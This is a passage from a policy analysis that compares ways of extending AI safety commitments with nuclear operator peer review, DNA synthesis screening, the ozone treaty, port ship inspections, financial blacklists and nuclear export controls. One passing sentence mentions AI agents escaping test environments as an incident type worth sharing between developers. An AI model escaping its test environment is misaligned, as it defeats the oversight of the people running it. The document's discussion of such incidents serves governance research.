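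Public opinion moved in the same direction as policy. WIN-Gallup International surveyed people in 47 countries in the weeks after Fukushima and found that support for nuclear power had fallen from 57% to 49%, while opposition had risen from 32% to 43%. The earlier figures rely on people's memories of their previous opinions, so the true change could have been larger or smaller.

A foreign accident seems to damage nuclear power most where it is already unpopular. Germany had decided to phase out its reactors a decade before Fukushima and had extended their lives only in 2010. The accident made that extension impossible to defend, but opposition to nuclear power already existed.

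Accidents abroad also raise costs for operators in countries that keep their reactors. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima*, which an anti-nuclear campaign group distributes, argues that every major accident has led to stricter safety requirements and higher costs. Some of those requirements were probably overdue, so higher costs do not prove that governments acted hastily.

Of the three kinds of protection set out earlier, the operators mainly wanted protection from public distrust and hasty regulation. Their safety depended on the total risk across all plants, because an accident at any plant could damage the whole industry, although people often say it depended on the weakest member. One bad plant can still account for much of the total. If 99 plants each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious accident in a given year and one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance, that one plant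 accounts for about half of the total risk. Halving the risk at the 99 good plants would reduce the total by about a quarter, while bringing the bad plant up to their standard would reduce it by about half. This is a strong reason to extend a standard to the worst operator before making it stricter for the best.

### What Fukushima exposed

The Fukushima Daiichi accident happened even though the plant's operator, Tepco, was a member of WANO. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant from day to day, and had paid much less attention to whether its design could survive a rare disaster, such as a wave high enough to flood the emergency generators. A plant could have done well in such a review and still have been unprepared for the tsunami.

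WANO corrected the most obvious gaps in its programme only after a third major accident. Its reviews now cover emergency preparedness and some aspects of design, and teams visit each plant at least every four years. Full membership had guaranteed that every operator took part in the same reviews, but not that the reviews covered the right danger.

### How DNA companies screen orders

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence that the customer sends as a computer file, then post it to the customer. Laboratories use this DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) recounts that in 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address.

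Unlike the nuclear operators, the DNA companies organised before a disaster. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common procedure. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* says they had spent more than three years consulting the FBI and other government agencies. Companies also had a commercial reason to act before the government did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that they wanted any later government requirements to be sensible.

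To screen an order, a DNA synthesis company first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning business away.

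Neither part is foolproof. Berman points out that official watchlists differ between countries and that a malicious customer may work at a respectable institution. A newer difficulty is that AI design tools can produce sequences that a database of known threats may not contain.

### How much of the market the consortium covers

IGSC members are usually said to make about 80% of the world's synthetic genes. Berman gives this figure for 36 member companies, but GEN, a biotechnology magazine, gave the same figure when the consortium had only its five founders. The market may have grown just fast enough to keep the share constant, but it seems more likely that people have kept repeating an old estimate.

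GEN's 80% figure is also limited to genes, which are fairly long pieces of DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that customers increasingly buy shorter pieces, and the consortium's share of those could be quite different.

Counting companies gives a much lower figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide map of more than 700 suppliers, of which 69, or less than 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without saying so, and many are probably small, so a 10% share of companies is compatible with an 80% share of sales. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a 2030 goal for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders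 and customers, and the public evidence suggests the industry is far from meeting it.

Even a reliable market share would overstate the protection, because most sales go to honest laboratories. If attackers chose suppliers as other customers do, companies with 80% of the market would screen 80% of their orders. Now suppose that half of the attackers deliberately look for a supplier that does not screen, and find one. The companies would then screen only 40% of the dangerous orders, although their market share had not changed. In general, if screening companies have a share *s* of the market and a fraction *q* of attackers avoid them, the share of dangerous orders that they screen is

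*s*(1 − *q*).

Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and public disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. This would lower *q*, but it conflicts with the openness that helps honest customers and governments identify the companies that screen.

### Suppliers that do not screen

A company that skips screening can charge less and deliver faster. Zakaria and colleagues describe this as free riding, because the careful companies pay for screening while the least strict supplier limits how much everyone gains from it. Gammack makes the same complaint and says a company without screening may win the order. So DNA companies want to prevent a biological attack and to protect themselves from losing business to competitors that screen less.

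Most suppliers outside the system do not seem to have rejected it. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used, mainly because few African countries have clear rules on DNA synthesis. Zakaria and colleagues add that cost and confusing, overlapping standards discourage small companies. Such companies may be easier to recruit than those that have considered the standard and refused it.

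Membership does not guarantee good screening either. Gammack calls the consortium's arrangement "largely an honor system". Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which nearly all the companies, including nearly all the consortium members, shipped material that effective screening should have stopped. A single test cannot measure how often this happens in ordinary business, but members did hardly better than non-members, which is a serious problem for a standard meant to make members safer.

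Protection against misuse of mail-order DNA therefore depends mostly on the weakest supplier, in Hirshleifer's sense. But an attacker also needs equipment, skill and time, and may be caught by other checks such as export licensing. Zakaria and colleagues compare these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Screening by some companies can still stop a careless attacker or delay a determined one.

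### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA in-house without having to order it from another company, which weakens any system that relies on suppliers. Open-weight AI models weaken developers' control in much the same way.

The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesiser can still build in a control. Under a new American policy, the machine must run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The European Commission has proposed a similar requirement. To defeat such a control, an owner would have to tamper with the physical machine, which is harder to share than an altered open-weight model.

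### Mandatory rules in 2026

The American policy dates from 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use government-tested screening tools, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can also count against their whole institution.

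Privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from anyone. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may choose to screen every order, but the policy does not require it to.

| Place | Rule | Who has to screen | Status in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | National policy tied to federal research funding | Suppliers that sell to federally funded buyers | In full force from October 2027 |
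| United Kingdom | Government guidance from 2024 | Nobody, because it is voluntary | In use |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Not yet law, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| China | No national screening guidance | Nobody, though some large companies do so as IGSC members | No change announced |

The European proposal would be the strictest of these. Mehta and Hopkins report that it includes audits and fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. In China, the large suppliers BGI and Tsingke belong to the IGSC and say they screen, so a voluntary standard reached companies there before any national rule.

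Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could also change practice abroad. Buyers in the United States make roughly 30–40% of the world's purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to comply to keep selling to them. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate is too high for the November policy, which leaves out private buyers. A foreign company could also screen only its American orders.

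Two bills in Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, but neither has passed. Much of the industry wants such a law, and after 17 years of voluntary screening, large American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole market because companies that screen bear a cost their competitors can avoid. Large companies may also find it easier to comply than small ones, so their support may be partly self-interested.

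### How far the comparison with AI goes

The nuclear comparison fits accidents during a developer's own training and testing much better than it fits the misuse of open-weight models. A nuclear plant stays where its owner built it and a regulator can shut it down, whereas a model whose weights are public can spread anywhere and a regulator cannot shut it down.

Competition is the other large difference between nuclear power and AI. Nuclear operators can show each other nearly everything, but an AI developer that lets a rival's engineers into its laboratory may lose its lead. DNA companies are more like AI developers because they compete for customers and ship across borders. However, a DNA company can stop dangerous orders once it starts screening, whereas an AI developer cannot add new safeguards to copies of a model that people already have.

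WANO is still evidence that companies from rival blocs can share a safety body when they fear the same loss of public trust. AI developers could begin by sharing information that has little commercial value, such as how an agent escaped from a test environment or how someone tried to steal a model's weights. A Chinese developer might accept such an exchange for its own protection without agreeing to limit what it builds.

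*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic AI regulation are fairly optimistic about borrowing from nuclear safety. Their proposals include reporting accidents and near misses, and requiring developers to show that risks are below a set threshold. These measures would help most with companies that a government already regulates, and would do little about a developer abroad unless its own government adopted them too.

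INPO's experience suggests that reviewers need the power to affect something a company values. Auditors under the White House Accord lack that power. If a bad audit led an insurer to raise the company's premiums, or a large customer to stop buying, the company would have a stronger reason to fix what the auditor found.

Fukushima and the DNA test are both reasons to check what members do instead of relying on their membership. Checking is easier for AI than for nuclear power in one respect, because outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission once its weights are published, whether or not the developer has signed a commitment.

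Zakaria and colleagues also warn against requiring the most advanced screening for entry, because suppliers that cannot yet manage it may give up altogether. They would start with basic checks and cheap tools, then raise the standard over time. For AI, this might mean asking a new signatory to run a few tests for dangerous abilities before expecting a full safety framework. However, a company might stop at the first step and still enjoy the reputation of a member, as some DNA companies may already do.

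DNA screening can also protect people from the AI models of developers that have signed no safety commitments. Someone who uses an open-weight model to design a virus still has to obtain the physical DNA, and a supplier that screens well may stop the order whichever model the customer used. This may be why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Screening would protect only against biological misuse, and only if the buyer could not turn to a supplier that does not screen.

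## Treaties and inspection regimes that press outsiders to comply

A company that sells DNA without screening orders faces no penalty for staying out of the consortium, and may win customers by doing so. Governments can make staying out harder because they control what enters their markets and ports and supervise their banks. They have tried this with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, unsafe ships, money laundering and nuclear exports. Their success depended largely on whether outsiders needed something the members controlled.

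### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s and 1980s, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The damage is the same wherever the gas escapes, so a country that gave up CFCs alone would have borne the whole cost for a small part of the benefit. It might also have lost factories to countries that still allowed CFCs.

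In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The treaty had a participation threshold, meaning it would take effect only once enough countries had joined. *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required at least eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Enough countries had ratified by 1 January 1989, the earliest date the treaty could take effect.

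The minimum share of world consumption of the chemicals prevented eleven small countries from bringing the treaty into force by themselves, and the minimum number of ratifications prevented two or three large ones from doing so. The share requirement also reassured countries that ratified early, since none had to restrict its own industry until most of the world's consumption was subject to the same limits.

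The negotiators also restricted trade with countries that had not ratified, called non-parties. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the original measures:

- Parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking effect.
- They would list products that contained the chemicals, and ban imports of those from non-parties too.
- They would consider a ban on products that manufacturers had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained any.
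- They could not give new subsidies or insurance for exports of equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals.

Customs officers can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but they cannot see whether a circuit board was cleaned with them. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban products made with CFCs but not containing them. UNEP's amended text of the treaty shows that the parties did extend the import ban to further chemicals as they added them to the treaty.

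The import bans penalised non-compliance rather than refusal to sign, so a non-party could avoid them by keeping to the treaty's limits. Parties could keep buying from such a country if a meeting of the parties found that it fully met those limits and it had supplied the data to prove this.

### How the trade ban and the fund changed the choice

Suppose that joining costs a country *c*, mainly for replacing CFCs, and that it earns a profit of *T* from exporting products that the ban would cover. If parties make up a share *k* of its foreign market, staying out costs it *kT*. If a fund pays *F* towards the cost of joining, a country that cares only about money joins when

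*kT* > *c* − *F*.

With a cost of 10, an export profit of 20 and a fund payment of 4, the formula gives these illustrative results:

| Parties' share of the market | Profit lost by staying out | Choice without the fund | Choice with the fund |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 | Stay out | Stay out |
| 40% | 8 | Stay out | Join |
| 67% | 13.3 | Join | Join |

Each country that joins raises the cost of staying out for the rest, whereas in Barrett's basic model outsiders gain more as an agreement grows. Because of the participation threshold, the parties already accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption when the ban began. Their share of any one exporter's market would differ from that figure, but it would usually be large enough that losing it would hurt the exporter.

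The trade ban was a weaker threat to countries that made CFCs mainly for domestic use. China and India expected to need many more refrigerators, and objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The original treaty let developing countries with low consumption comply ten years later, but did not guarantee them money. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The amended *Montreal Protocol* (1987) also has an article on technology transfer. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

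Money would have achieved little without substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and its competitors were developing replacements to sell as CFCs disappeared, so they had less reason to fight the treaty. Where no good replacement existed, the parties made exceptions. The encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol* lists asthma inhalers and fire suppression in aircraft and submarines as examples.

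The ozone treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as replacements. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so they worsened climate change. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, use them as an example of what can go wrong when separate agreements deal with related problems.

Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. The 1987 text required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and the parties agreed on a complete phase-out three years later. Cihon and colleagues note that negotiators usually have to choose between wide membership and strict rules, but that the successful agreements on trade and ozone gained both over time.

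It is hard to say how much of this success came from the trade ban, because the fund and the falling price of substitutes were also helping at the time. The parties also seldom had to use the ban, since nearly every country joined.

Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, so they did not need China's permission to detect the emissions.

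### Thresholds that gave holdouts a veto

A participation threshold can also prevent an agreement from taking effect. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, rejected the treaty in 2001. Russia had about 17%, and the remaining industrialised countries could not reach 55% without it. Russia did not ratify until late 2004, and could bargain in the meantime.

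The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests is even more demanding, because it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have all ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is not in force.

A high threshold for a treaty to take effect protects countries that join early, but it also gives each large holdout more power. The ozone negotiators avoided this partly by setting the threshold as a share that different combinations of countries could reach. They also included a trade ban to penalise countries that stayed out once the treaty began, which Kyoto lacked.

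### Inspecting ships whatever their flag

Shipowners can avoid strict rules by registering a ship in another country. The country of registration, called the flag state, is mainly responsible for making sure the ship is safe. Some flag states attract owners with low taxes, freedom to hire cheaper crews and light supervision. An owner can change a ship's flag without changing its route, so if a country tightened the rules for its own register, the same ships might keep using its harbours under new flags.

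In March 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Governments came under pressure to act, and in January 1982 fourteen European countries signed a broad agreement on safety, pollution and working conditions at sea, according to IAPH's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*. Each country agreed to inspect foreign ships in its own ports, whatever flag they flew, so the signatories did not need Liberia to join.

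The amended text of Paris MoU's *Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (1982) sets out how this works:

1. A shared information system gives every ship a risk profile, which determines how often and how thoroughly inspectors examine it.
2. Inspectors compare the ship, its papers and the crew's living conditions with international conventions.
3. If they find a fault that is clearly hazardous, they keep the ship in port until the crew repairs it, or let it go only as far as a repair yard. The owner pays for the inspection, and an appeal does not release the ship.
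4. A ship whose flag has a poor record can lose access to every port in the region after three detentions within two or three years. The first ban lasts at least three months, the second a year and the third two years.

The inspectors also apply a rule of "no more favourable treatment". If a flag state has not ratified a convention, its ships must still meet the convention's requirements when they visit a port that applies it. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of an international agreement on air pollution from ships. Many countries have not ratified it, but their ships must comply to pass an inspection. SuperyachtNews' *No more favourable treatment* explains that the rule gives owners less reason to shop for a lenient flag.

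### What inspectors find

Members of the Paris MoU carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to its *Port State Control* (2026). They found faults in 9,879 of them, detained ships 688 times (4.18% of inspections) and issued 19 bans.

These figures do not measure how safe the average ship is, because inspectors target risky ones. The Paris MoU considers the detention rate high compared with the years before the pandemic and found no single type of fault that explains it.

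The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags. A flag with a detention rate clearly below 7% over three years goes on the white list, and one with a rate clearly above 7% goes on the black list. To allow for chance, they calculate two limits from the number of inspections *N*:

*Np* ± (0.5 + *z*√(*Np*(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is 0.07 and *z* is 1.645, which corresponds to 95% certainty. Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of 369 and 433 detentions. They had 338, so Panama is on the white list. Cameroon's had 138 inspections and an upper limit of 15, but 44 detentions, which put Cameroon at the bottom of the black list. A white-listed flag helps a ship qualify as low risk, so its owner can expect fewer inspections.

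Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run the largest registers open to foreign owners. None of them belongs to the Paris agreement, but their ships accounted for 35% of the inspections in 2025, and all three flags are on the white list. Inspectors detained Liberian ships in 4.4% of inspections over three years, compared with 1.3% for Norwegian ships. The big open registers are therefore still less reliable than the best flags, but far more reliable than Cameroon, at 32%, or Tanzania, at 29%. Port inspection probably helped, since a register loses customers if its ships are often detained, but insurers and cargo owners were also demanding safer ships.

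A ship that never visits a member's port avoids these controls, but it can still spill oil on a member's beaches. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping, sometimes under false flags or with fraudulent certificates.

An owner might also send a substandard ship to another part of the world. Other regions limit this leakage by running their own inspection schemes. The largest, in the Asia-Pacific, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

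### Public lists of countries with weak financial controls

Money launderers look for countries with careless banks, much as a malicious customer might look for a DNA supplier that does not screen orders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. CNAS (2022) describes it as a 65-person body based in Paris. FATF reviews countries' controls and publicly names those that fall short, but it cannot fine them or change their laws.

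Countries on the FATF's "grey list" have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by a deadline (FATF, 2026). For those on its "black list", the FATF calls on every country to make extra checks on transactions and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures (FATF, 2025).

The FATF's grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18. The black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

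Many banks and regulators take a country's grey-listing into account, although it does not oblige foreign banks to treat every customer from that country differently. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas, in its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026), encouraged firms to consider the list when assessing risk, while acknowledging that the FATF did not ask for extra checks.

The political scientist Julia Morse argues that this private reaction gives the lists their power. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, describes a listing as information about risk, which may lead banks and investors to restrict a country's access to money. Local banks then find it harder to do business abroad. In Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist*, those banks press their own government for new laws. The penalty reaches the country whether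 or not it belongs to the FATF, and no government has to order it.

The evidence for this mechanism is disputed. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in the conference draft *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, found that listing had no measurable effect on cross-border portfolio investment (foreign holdings of assets such as shares and bonds). They had already found no effect on another type of asset. Listing could still delay ordinary payments and make them more expensive. But if they are right, governments may be changing their laws to avoid embarrassment, to please powerful countries, or because they expect a financial penalty that rarely comes.

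It is also uncertain how much the new laws change conduct. Côte d'Ivoire is an encouraging example. After its listing in October 2024, it strengthened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better access to company ownership information, and increased prosecutions for money laundering, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). FATF assessors visited the country before removing it from the list two years after the listing. Prosecutions are better evidence of changed conduct than a new law, though a country could still relax enforcement once it leaves the list.

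Other results are worse. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that assessors rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low in effectiveness. This shows that threatening a country achieves little if its government cannot do what the standard requires. The figure does not measure the effect of listing, because it includes countries that were never listed and reflects a lack of money and trained staff.

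A government may also accept the penalty. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list. Vietnam, on the grey list, has moved slowly, and FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* notes that the FATF will consider its next steps if Vietnam does not make tangible improvements by the next plenary. A list puts the most pressure on countries that want foreign money and can do what the FATF asks.

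### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries give up nuclear weapons, so it had not broken that treaty.

Although the main exporters of nuclear technology could not make India sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they could agree on what to sell. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975. France had not signed the treaty at that time either, so the group included a major supplier that the treaty did not bind. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

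Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group list sensitive goods and agree to export them only on certain conditions, such as international inspections to check that the buyer is not making weapons. In 1992, after inspectors discovered how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its secret weapons programme, the group added controls on goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. Members also agreed that most buyers of reactors and fuel would have to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The group's rules are not legally binding, so each government enforces them through its own export laws.

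These controls slowed some programmes. Canada stopped helping India after the 1974 test, and Indian engineers had to finish a Canadian-designed reactor in Rajasthan on their own. It entered commercial service in 1981, more than seven years after the first reactor at the site. In 1978, France backed out of supplying Pakistan with a plant for extracting plutonium.

By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with stolen designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan bought many of these parts in Europe, in some cases because export control lists did not yet cover them. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

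From the late 1980s Khan and his associates themselves sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan did not belong to the suppliers' group, and neither did Malaysia, where a factory made centrifuge parts for Libya, or the United Arab Emirates, where the network traded from Dubai. In October 2003 American and European authorities diverted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. Intelligence agencies had uncovered the network through years of surveillance, not through checks on export licences.

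The network also gave Libya drawings of a nuclear weapon, and Swiss investigators found electronic weapon designs belonging to engineers who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could be sure there were no other copies.

Controls on physical goods still helped after centrifuge designs had leaked, because building a centrifuge also takes special metals, precise machinery and people who know how to use them. Libya had bought designs and thousands of parts but was still far from having a weapon when it gave up its program. A suppliers' club can therefore delay a country with little industry of its own by years, but it has much less effect on one that can make the parts or buy them outside the club.

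In April 2004 the UN Security Council tried to bring outside suppliers under similar rules by requiring every country to control exports that could help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has also made concessions to India, a large outsider. In 2008 it exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, after India agreed to inspections of its civilian ones. India gained access to foreign fuel and reactors, kept its weapons and still did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

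### The four regimes compared

| | Ozone | Shipping | Finance | Nuclear exports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What members control | CFCs and similar chemicals | The condition of ships and crews' working conditions | Safeguards against money laundering | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology |
| Where they can reach outsiders | Customs | Ports | Foreign banks and investors | Purchases from member countries |
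| Penalty | Loss of trade | Repair costs, detention and bans | Extra checks and possibly less finance | Refusal to supply |
| Inducement | Money and extra time for poorer countries | Fewer inspections | Removal from the list | Access to civilian technology |
| Result | Every country joined, with some later cheating | Large open registers reached the white list, but some ships avoid ports | Many countries changed their laws, with uneven effects on conduct | Delay, but no protection against theft or outside sellers |

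Of the four, only the ozone regime needed outsiders to join. Port inspectors judge each ship on its condition, and a country can leave the grey list without becoming a FATF member. This is promising for AI, because Moonshot might change how it prepares a model for foreign customers even if it never signs a Western commitment.

### Whether AI has an equivalent checkpoint

A model's weights are a file that anyone can download without going through a port, a bank or a customs office. But people need computers to run a model, and developers need money and chips to build one, so governments can still intervene at some points.

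The closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's import ban would be a ban on selling products that use a careless developer's model. Large companies would mostly obey. But a product that runs on Kimi K3 can look the same as one that runs on another model, much like the circuit boards that customs officers could not tell apart. The ban would also do little to deter a developer that gives its weights away, because that developer has little export profit (*T*) to lose.

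The effect of a participation threshold would depend heavily on what it measures. The top American AI developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, or 94% of the two groups' combined total. If an AI agreement took effect once its members had two-thirds of that total, the American developers could bring it into force without any Chinese developer. If negotiators also required several Chinese signatures, they would give those companies a veto like the one Russia had over the Kyoto Protocol.

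AI also has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals that made the ozone treaty practical. The equivalent would be an open-weight model that is as useful as today's best but whose dangerous abilities users cannot restore, and no developer has shown that it can reliably make one. Without such a model, a developer that stopped publishing dangerous weights would give up much of what attracts its users.

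Trade measures may be harder to adopt now than they were in 1987. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided them for fear of breaching the rules of the World Trade Organization, which began work in 1995. They add that the powerful countries leading in AI may be the most opposed to global regulation.

Regulating the companies that host large models would be closer to port inspection. Most people who use K3 rent access from such a company, and a host in a signatory's country has to obey that country's laws. The government could apply the same safety tests to every model sold there, whether or not its developer had signed. It could test published weights without the developer's permission, just as a port inspector can board a Liberian ship without Liberia's permission.

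But an inspector can stop a ship by detaining it, whereas a government that stops one host from offering a model leaves every other copy in use. A criminal who runs the model on a private server abroad would avoid inspection, like a tanker that passes the coast without stopping. Inspecting hosts would therefore protect ordinary customers and stop careless misuse, but would do little against a determined attacker.

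Ranking developers the way the port authorities rank flags would also be difficult. A flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on the lists, and most AI developers release far fewer important models than that. Testers could run many tests on each model, but the results would not be independent, because a single flaw could affect them all.

A public list like the FATF's would be easier to start. The Future of Life Institute already grades developers, but no regulator tells banks, insurers or hosts to use those grades. A list endorsed by governments would press companies that want foreign customers or investors. Moonshot might respond, because its licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with it before selling access to K3. DeepSeek's MIT licence for R1 has no such requirement, so DeepSeek would have less foreign income at risk. A developer that relied on its own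 government for money could ignore the list, as North Korea ignores the FATF's.

Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent to centrifuge parts, and controls on both work before the dangerous product exists. After that the two cases differ, because Khan's customers still had to build factories to use his designs, while someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product and can run it on rented computers within hours.

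## Ways to extend the coverage of AI commitments

Nobody can stop a published model at a border, so most proposals for widening AI commitments are meant to influence developers before they publish. Some would bind only companies that are already willing, while others would use a developer's customers, its government or the companies that host its models to put pressure on it if it refuses to sign. Each proposal challenges at least one of the four premises of the argument against a regional standard.

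### Amodei's three-step plan

The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* starts with American companies and works outwards. Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
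2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei does not insist on a strict order for the steps. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that they stop training.

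Embedded evaluators address the part of premise 4 that concerns competition between signatories. If OpenAI can trust an evaluator's confirmation that Anthropic is holding a model back, it has less reason to suspect cheating and to hurry. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors are backed by a regulator's legal powers, which METR lacks.

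Outside evaluation of American laboratories may be necessary for an agreement with China, because the Chinese government is unlikely to trust an American promise that no outsider can check. However, evaluating American laboratories provides no information about Chinese ones such as Moonshot.

Other American executives supported the plan, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators that month. Governments were less welcoming. China's Foreign Ministry responded with a rebuke, and according to an NDTV headline, China called American warnings about AI "fear marketing". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His opposition does not prevent companies from admitting evaluators, but it matters more for the second step, because Amodei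 expects some kinds of coordination between companies to need government support.

Another problem with the plan is that it may not allow a long enough delay. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. If, as in the earlier formula, American developers are six months ahead and half of Chinese progress depends on them, a total delay of 12 months would use up the whole lead, and a delay of 24 months would put Chinese developers six months in front. On those figures, coordination among democracies could provide one year at most. A second year would require either Chinese participation or a longer lead.

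### Whether to start without China

Critics of a regional start argue that it makes a later agreement with China harder. The first members choose the definitions, tests and auditors, so a Chinese company that joined later would be accepting rules written by its rivals. Amodei's plan is especially open to this criticism because he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the standard is meant to make AI safer or to keep China behind.

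Safety practices have already spread from one region to another. The companies behind the Chinese industry commitments borrowed from the Seoul text, although most of them had not signed it. They left out its promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. This suggests that Chinese developers will borrow from a foreign standard more readily than they will sign it, and that they may drop the most demanding part.

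Waiting for China also delays the reduction in risk. In the earlier example of seven developers, the chance of a serious incident would be about four percentage points higher in each year that the five signatories waited for the other two. A sensible compromise is to begin with the willing companies but leave the list of tests open to revision, and to keep the safety standard separate from export policy so that a Chinese company can adopt the standard without endorsing the policy.

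### Promises that take effect when rivals join

A company that is willing to take a burdensome precaution only if its rivals do the same can make a conditional promise. For example, it could promise to pause at a certain level of danger, with the promise taking effect once four named competitors have promised to pause too. An escape clause, by contrast, binds the company from the start. A conditional promise weakens premise 4 because no signatory has to bear the burden alone. If the named rivals include outside developers, it could also make premise 3 false.

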